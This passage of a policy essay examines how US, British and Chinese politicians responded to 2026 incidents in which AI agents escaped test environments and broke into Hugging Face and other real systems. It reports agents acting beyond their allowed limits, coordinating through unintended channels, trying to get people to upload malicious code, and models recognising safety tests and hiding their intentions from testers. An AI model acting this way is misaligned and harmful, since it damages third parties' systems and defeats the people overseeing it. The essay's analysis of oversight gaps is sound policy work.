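None of these studies tested whether policymakers knew more afterwards. The email results measure attention, while ControlAI's signatures and the Harvard estimates at best measure persuasion. The exercises come closest to testing readiness, but they had no comparison group, so they can't show that playing made anyone readier.

Zelizer had already used a design that could be adapted to AI. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes preparing briefings on 16 bills and meeting about 75 legislators to brief each of them on four of the bills, picked at random. He could then compare each legislator's support for those four bills with the same legislator's support for the other twelve, so general enthusiasm for legislation couldn't explain a difference.

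A trial on AI agents could replace the bills with topics. One briefing might explain how permissions limit what an agent can do, another how models recognise tests, and a third how well chatbots persuade people. Each legislator or aide would hear about four of twelve topics, chosen at random, and answer questions on all twelve a couple of months later. The wait matters because the effects of a conversation can fade, as they did in the persuasion experiments. Volunteers would still be more interested in AI than their colleagues, but that would not bias the comparison between topics.

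The trial should include some questions whose correct answers are reassuring. For example, giving a chatbot personal information about someone made it barely more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A politician who had learned the evidence would get that question right, while one who had only been frightened by the briefing would probably get it wrong. The trial could also randomly assign a campaigner or a parliamentary researcher to give the briefing, to test whether legislators learn less from people who want their signature.

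The main difficulty would be sample size. In the Southern legislature, the staff member was assigned only 29 legislators, and their support was ten points higher than the control group's in the raw figures. The difference shrank to four points once Camp and colleagues adjusted for which bills had been randomly assigned to the staff member. A trial on AI would need to cover several legislatures or run for a long time.

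ControlAI could run a simpler version without extra meetings. It took well over a year to brief 140 offices, so most had to wait. It could randomly choose which of the politicians who had agreed to a meeting to brief first, then ask both groups the same dozen questions before briefing the second group. RAND could do something similar with its exercises, where fifty-two sessions would have been enough to try it. It could brief half the groups beforehand and have judges who didn't know which groups had been briefed score all the groups' decisions against a checklist written in advance.

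## How US politicians reacted to the agent incidents and warnings of 2026

Nobody has run a trial like that on AI agents, but the second half of 2026 provided a rough natural experiment. In July and August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had gone beyond the limits of their tests and acted on real systems. Researchers had long warned of such behaviour, and US politicians now had to respond to it in public.

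In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, connected to the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic reported a similar scare, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that about 1,000 agents attacked Hugging Face, while *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), from the Florida television station WPLG, reports "thousands".

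The agents were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so this was an accident and a temporary loss of control rather than misuse by a criminal. It showed that agents can break into a real organisation's systems without a person directing the attack. A politician who denied this after July was wrong, but experts disagreed about whether AI might kill everyone.

About two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release. The White House shared an outline with a few companies but did not publish it. By September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to get them (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

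### A resignation gets Congress's attention

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He gave up his equity in Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

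On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed. Two days later Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging his own closed briefing, with planned speakers including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

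People with knowledge of the Senate's negotiations on an AI safety bill said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill, even though Coxon's post contained no new evidence of what agents can do. The break-in did provide such evidence, and it had already been public for seven weeks. In an experiment with state legislators, Schiff and Schiff had found that a story attracts at least as much attention as expert information. Coxon's resignation was a compelling story because a researcher had given up a fortune to warn the public.

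Congress was still in its summer recess when dozens of members responded to Coxon, so the recess doesn't fully explain the delay. Some members may have reacted to the break-in in July and received less coverage. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent Altman 16 questions about the break-in and OpenAI's response, with a deadline of 1 October.

Coxon's claim changed slightly as it spread. Solender's article opens by saying that AI could end humanity "in the next decade", or by 2036, whereas Coxon's deadline was about four years away. Coxon had also written about what AI developers believe could happen, without giving a probability. A member who read only the coverage might have reacted to a different claim from the one he made.

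### Seven proposals and no law

The House had only four working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections on 3 November. The best chance of a law before then was a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were disagreeing about how far it should go.

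By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill.

Two other senators tried and failed to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried in mid-September with a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried on 29 September with a bill to create an AI safety board. Because a single senator can block a bill this way, neither failure shows what most senators thought. The headline of The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) misleadingly makes Kennedy's failure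 sound like a decision by the whole chamber.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Position at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Talks stalled |
| A kill switch that companies control | Kennedy (R) | Failed to get unanimous consent |
| An AI safety board in the Commerce Department | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Cruz objected |
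| A federal programme to test advanced AI | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sponsors were pressing for a vote |
| A kill switch and government shutdown orders | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | No House vote in sight |
| Public safety frameworks from large developers | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | No House vote in sight |
| A ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Unveiled on 23 September |

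*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describe the first and last proposals.

Several of these proposals were not new. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the warnings had "breathed new life into" existing bills. Even the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had worked on in the previous Congress. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about agents' ability to cause havoc, but the bill they wanted a vote on suggests that they already had few doubts. As Jervis would have expected, members mostly treated the incidents as support for what they already wanted. It is therefore hard to tell whether they had learned anything, though some had already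 wanted sensible things.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative, told CNN that people must be able to turn off agents that go rogue. If they can't, he said, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse on an island. He was right about the problem but only partly right about how it works, because a kill switch is useful only if someone notices in time, decides to use it and can reach every computer the agent is running on. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the break-in. Hawley also accused the company of failing to take protective measures once it discovered the incident. If both accounts are right, a switch alone would not have fixed the main problem.

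### What the sceptics said

President Trump's dismissal was the bluntest. On 14 September he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. Read literally, the part about "all other things bad" was false, because it would include the break-in that OpenAI had disclosed. Nobody can yet prove or disprove that AI will destroy humanity, though many informed people think it unlikely.

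"Hoax" also implies that people were lying. Trump began the post by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He found such calls suspicious, but they could equally be a reason to believe the leaders, since people don't usually invent a danger to ruin their own business.

In another post that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Two weeks later, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, disputed this at a Senate hearing, saying that agents were exposing gaps in the laws that protect people and infrastructure from cyberattacks. Even if Trump were right about the law, the power to punish a company afterwards does not stop an agent that is already inside someone else's computers.

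Trump's remarks on 29 September are better evidence of how he pictured the risk. He told reporters that he believed frontier models would be used for good, and "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Catching criminals is a reasonable response to misuse, but it doesn't fit the summer's incidents, in which agents did the damage during legitimate tests. Trump may have understood the difference and chosen a simpler message, but nothing he said in these remarks showed that he understood it.

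House Speaker Mike Johnson took a more moderate position. He thought fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated, which is a matter of judgement. His argument against acting was weaker, because it treated different policies as if they were the same. On 13 September he told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. Two days later he said that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Yet of the seven proposals, only the one from Sanders and Greg Casar came close to a moratorium. The others would have let development continue under conditions such as tests, safety plans or a way to shut models down. Warner argued that such conditions need not help China, in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen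 AI safety* (2026).

Johnson also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and an agreement to slow down together may break competition law. Hawley said that the companies were already lobbying for an exemption.

Johnson seemed better informed about the pace of change. He said on 29 September that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and concluded that Congress should keep deliberating. A reasonable argument for this is that companies can update voluntary standards faster than Congress can amend a law. But if a committee deliberates for another year, its proposals may also be out of date by the time it reports.

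Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, disagreed with Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but still wanted regulation to start with industry. He proposed that companies work out how to regulate themselves and how to penalize any company that broke the rules. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Tillis was retiring, so he had less to lose than most Republicans by contradicting the president, and some of his colleagues may have privately agreed with him.

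One sceptic, a Democratic ranking member (the senior member of the minority party on a committee), spoke to Solender anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Someone who has heard many false alarms may reasonably be suspicious of the next one. But the lawmaker offered no view of the evidence, and it isn't clear which of Coxon's claims the lawmaker was disputing. His claim that AI developers hold this belief was well supported, since colleagues had confirmed it under their own names. Experts dispute whether the developers are right.

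The same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grasp of AI, but thought "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about it extensively when a new select committee could do the work. Members of Congress can't study everything and have good reason to rely on specialised committees, but this one did not yet exist. The interview is better evidence than most of the speeches because the lawmaker had no public image to protect and was candid about not planning to learn much.

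### What those who wanted action said

Politicians who were alarmed made mistakes too. Greg Landsman, a Democratic representative, compared AI with the national debt and called AI regulation "so straightforward", because everyone, including the industry, wanted it. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, but agreeing that there should be rules is easier than agreeing on what they should be, as Cruz and Klobuchar were finding out. The technical problem is also difficult. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that models' capabilities were outpacing research on how to make them pursue their developers' intended goals, known as alignment.

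Party interest clearly affected what some members said. Joe Morelle, another Democratic representative, called AI an enormous issue that should be a top priority in the next Congress, and said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing about it. Action in the next Congress could come too late for a danger that might arrive within months. But Democrats controlled neither chamber and could not force a vote, which partly explains the wait. Morelle's remark shows that he was aware of the risk and was thinking about the election, but it gives little evidence of how well he understood the risk.

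Party interest can't explain everything, though. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties. Luna, Hawley and Kennedy pressed for action against the wishes of their own party's president, and the anonymous ranking member disagreed with many fellow Democrats.

Distrust of AI companies also didn't follow party lines. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would put safety before shareholders. At the hearing, Hawley complained that executives admit their product is out of control and then deny responsibility for it. He rejected both an antitrust exemption and any rules written by the companies. Trump's "hoax" post had also questioned the companies' motives, but on 29 September he said they could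 be trusted to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people".

These suspicions are reasonable. A company can benefit from alarm that makes its models look powerful or leads to rules that suit it better than its rivals. But OpenAI also faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had to warn prospective investors about unpredictable legal claims. The motives behind a warning also don't affect whether the break-in happened, so a politician who distrusts all of Altman's predictions can still ask what OpenAI's agents did in July.

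Hawley was unsure whether AI would ever cause human extinction, but he was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents, including recent attacks on US government agencies. He asked OpenAI for details, held a hearing and proposed penalties. The penalties are debatable, but he distinguished what had already happened from what might happen, which few of his colleagues did in public.

### The accord and the hearing

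On 29 September, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson met technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking, accept outside evaluation and have an independent committee of the board review progress. The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

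Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a document that treated hacking by AI models as a problem for companies to control. He may have changed his mind, or he may have signed it to avoid legislation, which he still opposed. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

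The accord had no means of enforcement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other, because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they can expose only those they find out about, and they also share an interest in avoiding regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the accord was in many ways a positive step but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

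Trump also signed an order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The change is likely to make discussions of risk less precise, because an official who reads the term in a federal memo may have to work out whether it means the superintelligence that some members of Congress want to ban or an office chatbot.

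Hawley chaired the Senate hearing on rogue agents the next day. The witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems would advance beyond their developers' ability to control them, though specialists in general are more divided. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, warned that future swarms of agents could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He asked Congress to make companies disclose incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control.

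Hobbhahn told the senators that models are becoming better at recognising safety tests and will try to hide their true intentions from testers. This matters for the accord because an outside audit provides weaker evidence if a model behaves differently while being audited. As a remedy, Hobbhahn suggested giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout a model's development.

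The hearing is the best sign that the episode improved politicians' knowledge as well as getting their attention, since it gave senators an accurate account of something probably new to many of them. But only one subcommittee held it, and nobody tested what its members remembered afterwards. Interest was shallower elsewhere. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm, according to several who were there.

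### Who would take the call

The public record contains little sign that the government used the Hugging Face break-in to work out what it would do if an agent escaped again. Responsibility for AI in Congress is split among committees that rarely act together, and a subcommittee for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the hearing on rogue agents. The White House was still choosing an "AI czar" at the end of September. Trump could name three agencies that might pursue wrongdoers, but that is a different power from being able to order an agent off a network.

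The government may be better prepared than it looks. Hawley said he was glad that the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced AI, though he wanted a firmer procedure. The August review may also work well. But outsiders can't judge a secret procedure, and officials in other departments may not know it exists. Before the incidents, IST's respondents had complained that there was no procedure for responding to a warning about loss of control. By the end of September, the government had announced nothing that clearly addressed this complaint.

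Some members were counting on the election to change this. House Democrats had been preparing a select committee on AI that could compel testimony, in case they won the chamber. Bill Foster, one of its main advocates, said his constituents consistently ranked AI among their top issues, if not first. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were also preparing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House.

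By early December, a month after the midterms, no federal AI safety law appears to have passed. Cruz had said that his committee could take up a bill between the election and January, when the new Congress meets. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy said in September that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the weeks after them too.

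## What British and Chinese authorities have said and done

In the United States, a law was hindered by an approaching election, a president who called the danger a hoax and a Senate in which one member can block a bill. Britain and China had none of these obstacles. A British government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants, and the Chinese Communist Party has no opposition to persuade. The British and Chinese responses help show how much of the American reaction was due to American politics.

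### Questions in the House of Lords

In 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the British government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" from AI were exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. Two years later, and months before the agent incidents, several peers complained that the government wasn't worried enough.

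On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and urged ministers to start talks with other countries about safety controls. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said that the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Under this policy, existing regulators focus more on the hospital or bank that uses an AI system than on the company that develops it. This does little about Hunt's concern, because an agent can escape from its developer before anyone has put it to use, as OpenAI's agents did six months later.

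Lord Clement-Jones asked why the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law 18 months after promising binding regulation of the most powerful models. Lloyd replied that the government does not speculate about future legislation. Lord Browne asked her to assure the House that the existing regulatory structures were adequate. She described efforts to give regulators more expertise but did not give that assurance.

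A week later Baroness Berger asked when the government thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it was expected within a couple of years, which he had not said. Lord Ranger then told the House that most experts predicted 2040 to 2045, if at all. None of them gave a probability. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might follow California, where developers must publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a large model. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Leong answered that the government would equip 10 million people with AI skills by 2030 and support small businesses.

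Such answers are weak evidence of what a minister knows. Leong was a whip speaking for somebody else's department, and a minister can't invent policy on the spot. He was more informative when Lord Tarassenko asked about the speed of progress. He said the AI Security Institute had carried out more than 30 tests of frontier models for dangers including self-replication and deception. The government therefore knew which dangers to look for, but Leong did not say what it would do if a model failed.

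### One minister, before and after the incidents

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister since September 2025, has changed how he describes the risks. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer that December, Narayan (2025) said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it warranted close attention.

He sounded less concerned in February, when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He described AI as "an algorithmic method that is not novel". He also welcomed that international discussion had moved from what he called "super long-term risk" at the Bletchley Park summit to existing harms, such as those to children. Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP, replied that AI's impacts were new even if the technology was not, and Narayan agreed.

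The committee's most useful questions were about regulators' powers. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system over risks found during its development. Narayan mentioned conditions on automated decisions in data law, but most of the rules he described apply after release. Three regulators had told the committee that none of them could stop a new AI product from being used, and Narayan did not dispute this. Onwurah asked whether anyone had finished an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation, which MPs had first requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI and could not speak for regulators outside his department.

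Some parliamentarians asked less precise questions. Two months earlier, the same committee had questioned the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the business professor Ethan Mollick (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Sir Desmond Swayne, who had just read the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asked about building a bunker and how worried the witnesses were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy said 11 and Mollick said four or five, but these numbers are hard to use because they don't refer to any event or date. Lord Murray more usefully asked what the witnesses expected over the next ten years and how certain they were.

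By September Narayan had a seat at the cabinet table under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and agents had attacked real systems. On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament a detailed and largely accurate account. Agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment. Hundreds of them had coordinated through an unintended channel, and some had tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. He also explained, as most politicians did not, that in some cases developers had told models they were in a simulation, and the models kept treating the situation as simulated after they reached the real internet. A developer who assumed that every escaped agent was plotting would miss this cause.

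Narayan said that known security measures and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That is reassuring only if developers use them. One of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute, which has more expertise than most companies that will run agents. Narayan added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, so ordinary precautions by the victims had not been enough.

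In the same statement, Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, about a fivefold increase a year, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. A minister who took these figures seriously would plan for agents to become more capable.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London in October, Narayan (2026) said that the country was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that he also thought Britain's cyber defences were likely to be breached. His example was an OpenAI agent that had been looking up public spending on medicines when it got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare portal. Bot Mutiny's *UK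 AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), which quotes The Guardian, says he stressed that the task was "benign". Narayan understood that an agent can do harm without a criminal instructing it, which Trump's remarks about catching wrongdoers did not reflect.

Narayan may have learned a lot between February and October, or he may have been following a new prime minister's line. Officials usually help write such statements, so the details show that at least people close to him understood the incidents.

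### A letter with four questions

Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the attack on Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but the committee does not appear to have published one. Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September is the closest to an answer.

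| What Onwurah asked | What Narayan's statement contained |
|---|---|
| What the incident means for Britain's AI safety framework | Controls had not been robust enough, and the government would consider changing cybersecurity standards and guidance |
| Which incidents companies have to report, and whether those rules are adequate | No answer |
| What the government has discussed with developers about containment, and how confident it is in their tests | The AI Security Institute works with developers, but he did not say how confident the government was |
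| Whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient | No direct answer |

The statement is clearer about what happened than about who would have to do what next time. It does not specify whether a company would have to tell the British government that an agent had escaped. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which is compatible with any policy, including doing nothing.

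Narayan announced that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team or system for responding to agent incidents. This is a more direct response to the problem than anything the US government had announced by the end of September. It also suggests that Britain did not yet have all the capacity it needed.

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answered some of Onwurah's questions in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety, three of which closely match the Hugging Face case: insufficient controls on models before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents, and no power to halt deployment. The committee also pointed out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will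 disclose an incident.

Members of the committee had struggled to question the institute. They asked for a meeting in July, but the institute did not respond until September, and then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Even so, the MPs' list of what was missing was more exact than the one ministers had given them.

### A ban, a new power and a refusal

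The Labour MP Alex Sobel went much further than the committee. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders. It would also require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

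Sobel's bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, circumvent or neutralise the human authorities responsible for it. This definition is clearer than "AI smarter than people", but somebody would have to establish that a system had this ability before it used it. Testing is the obvious way, but the results are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Sobel was right that nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence under control. He was less careful when he described it as certain to be "a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger the country, since nobody has built one.

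His position has support, but neither Parliament nor the government has adopted ControlAI's statement. Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, wants to restrict one kind of AI and build more of the others. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that she also wants serious investment in British AI.

The British government was divided in October over how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). That month it proposed an addition to its cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

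On 6 December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one, and he opposed legally requiring independent tests before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His position can be reconciled with a power to inspect some companies, since that is different from a duty on all of them. But days earlier Blaise Metreweli, who heads the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

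Reynolds's argument is compatible with accepting the danger. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and officials fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to US models. A law intended to make AI safer would then leave the government knowing less about it. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies want British customers, so Britain has some leverage, though nobody knows how much until a government tries to use it. The officials' fear also supports the committee's complaint, because a government that can't regulate for fear of losing information depends on the companies for what it knows.

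By early December, Britain, like the United States, had no law on frontier AI safety, even though the British government had described the danger as real. So partisan conflict and a sceptical president can't fully explain American inaction.

### The essay in *Qiushi*

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also described an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster, and warned that AI might then pursue unexpected aims and even endanger humanity's survival.

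Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, though the warning about human survival is just as striking in either translation.

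A party journal is good evidence of what officials are allowed to say. Its editors are unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that the leadership finds unacceptable, and officials read it to learn how to discuss a subject. After November, few senior officials could reasonably say they had never come across the idea. But the essay doesn't show how likely Xi Jinping thinks extinction is, or whether any ministry will spend money to prevent it. It also appeared days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind.

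Xi's words are more direct evidence of his views, but vaguer. He told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as risks and challenges never met before. Zhang quotes this in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary for the party-run *Global Times*, and lists the dangers, putting loss of control last, after biased algorithms, misuse of data, deepfakes and lost jobs. Writers in the party press have also raised subtler effects. In July, Wang (2026) asked in *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, published in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, what people lose if they outsource their thinking to AI, a concern that resembles the gradual handover of decisions.

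### Whether China ignores the risks

The essay shows that at least one person in authority in China takes loss of control seriously, although opponents of regulation in Washington often treat the country as a rival that cares only about winning. Chinese specialists had already discussed the problem for years. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors included Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems.

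Some of the Chinese work also deals specifically with agents. In *人工智能时代网络空间的本体重构与治理转型*, a paper from Fudan University, Cai describes autonomous agents whose actions across borders often have unintended results. No human is clearly in charge of key steps, so responsibility gets lost among the suppliers of the model, computing power, data and platform. Cai's description fits what happened in the summer of 2026.

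Chinese scholars also disagree with their Western counterparts about how to think about the danger. Yampolskiy had told British parliamentarians that the world could reuse the methods it applies to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) object that the nuclear comparison hides differences in how the technologies work and in their effects, and encourages people to see AI as a new cold war between two powers and overlook everyone else. A peer made a related point in the Lords in June, noting that private companies, not government laboratories, are developing AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Rejecting the nuclear comparison is compatible with taking the risk seriously.

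*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese state research academy CAICT, presents safety as the core of a "development flywheel" and acknowledges that defences are still exploratory and that AI systems are getting harder to test. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover models during testing, which is when the summer's agents escaped and where Britain's point-of-use approach is weak. So far this is a promise, and how much it helps will depend on what the standards require.

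None of this shows that China will slow down. jacquesthibs reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Chinese companies are openly pursuing something close to what the *Qiushi* essay describes as a possible threat to humanity. American politicians who say that China is racing have evidence for it, but they are wrong to infer that its leaders must be unaware of the danger, since American companies have also raced while warning about it.

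The two governments seem similarly aware of the risks. Britain has published a fuller account of how the agents escaped, which is better evidence that its understanding is accurate, though Chinese specialists describe the same problems. Calibration is harder to compare because Narayan cited a measured rate of progress, while Xi's remark and the planning agency's promise contain no forecast to check.

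Readiness is the hardest to compare fairly. Outsiders know about Britain's gaps because MPs can question ministers and publish a list of what is missing. Chinese officials face much less public questioning, so the lack of a similar list doesn't mean they know who would shut down an escaped agent.

The day after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's published account of the meeting is brief and adds little. If the two governments published a test that both would require before release, or a duty to tell each other about escaped agents, that would be much better evidence of what each government believes than an essay.

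## What laws and official rules say about agents

By early December 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had a national law on frontier AI safety, but the European Union, California and New York had adopted rules for companies that develop frontier models. Legal texts are a different kind of evidence from speeches because their drafters have to decide which dangers to define, which companies to cover and who must report what.

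Lance Gooden, a Republican member of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote in the Washington Examiner that policymakers were still focused on what AI can say, even though it had begun to take actions. His article, *Don’t fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it* (2026), was published five days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. He asked who is responsible when an agent breaks a contract, gets into data it shouldn't or causes damage that nobody can easily explain.

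### What most state laws address

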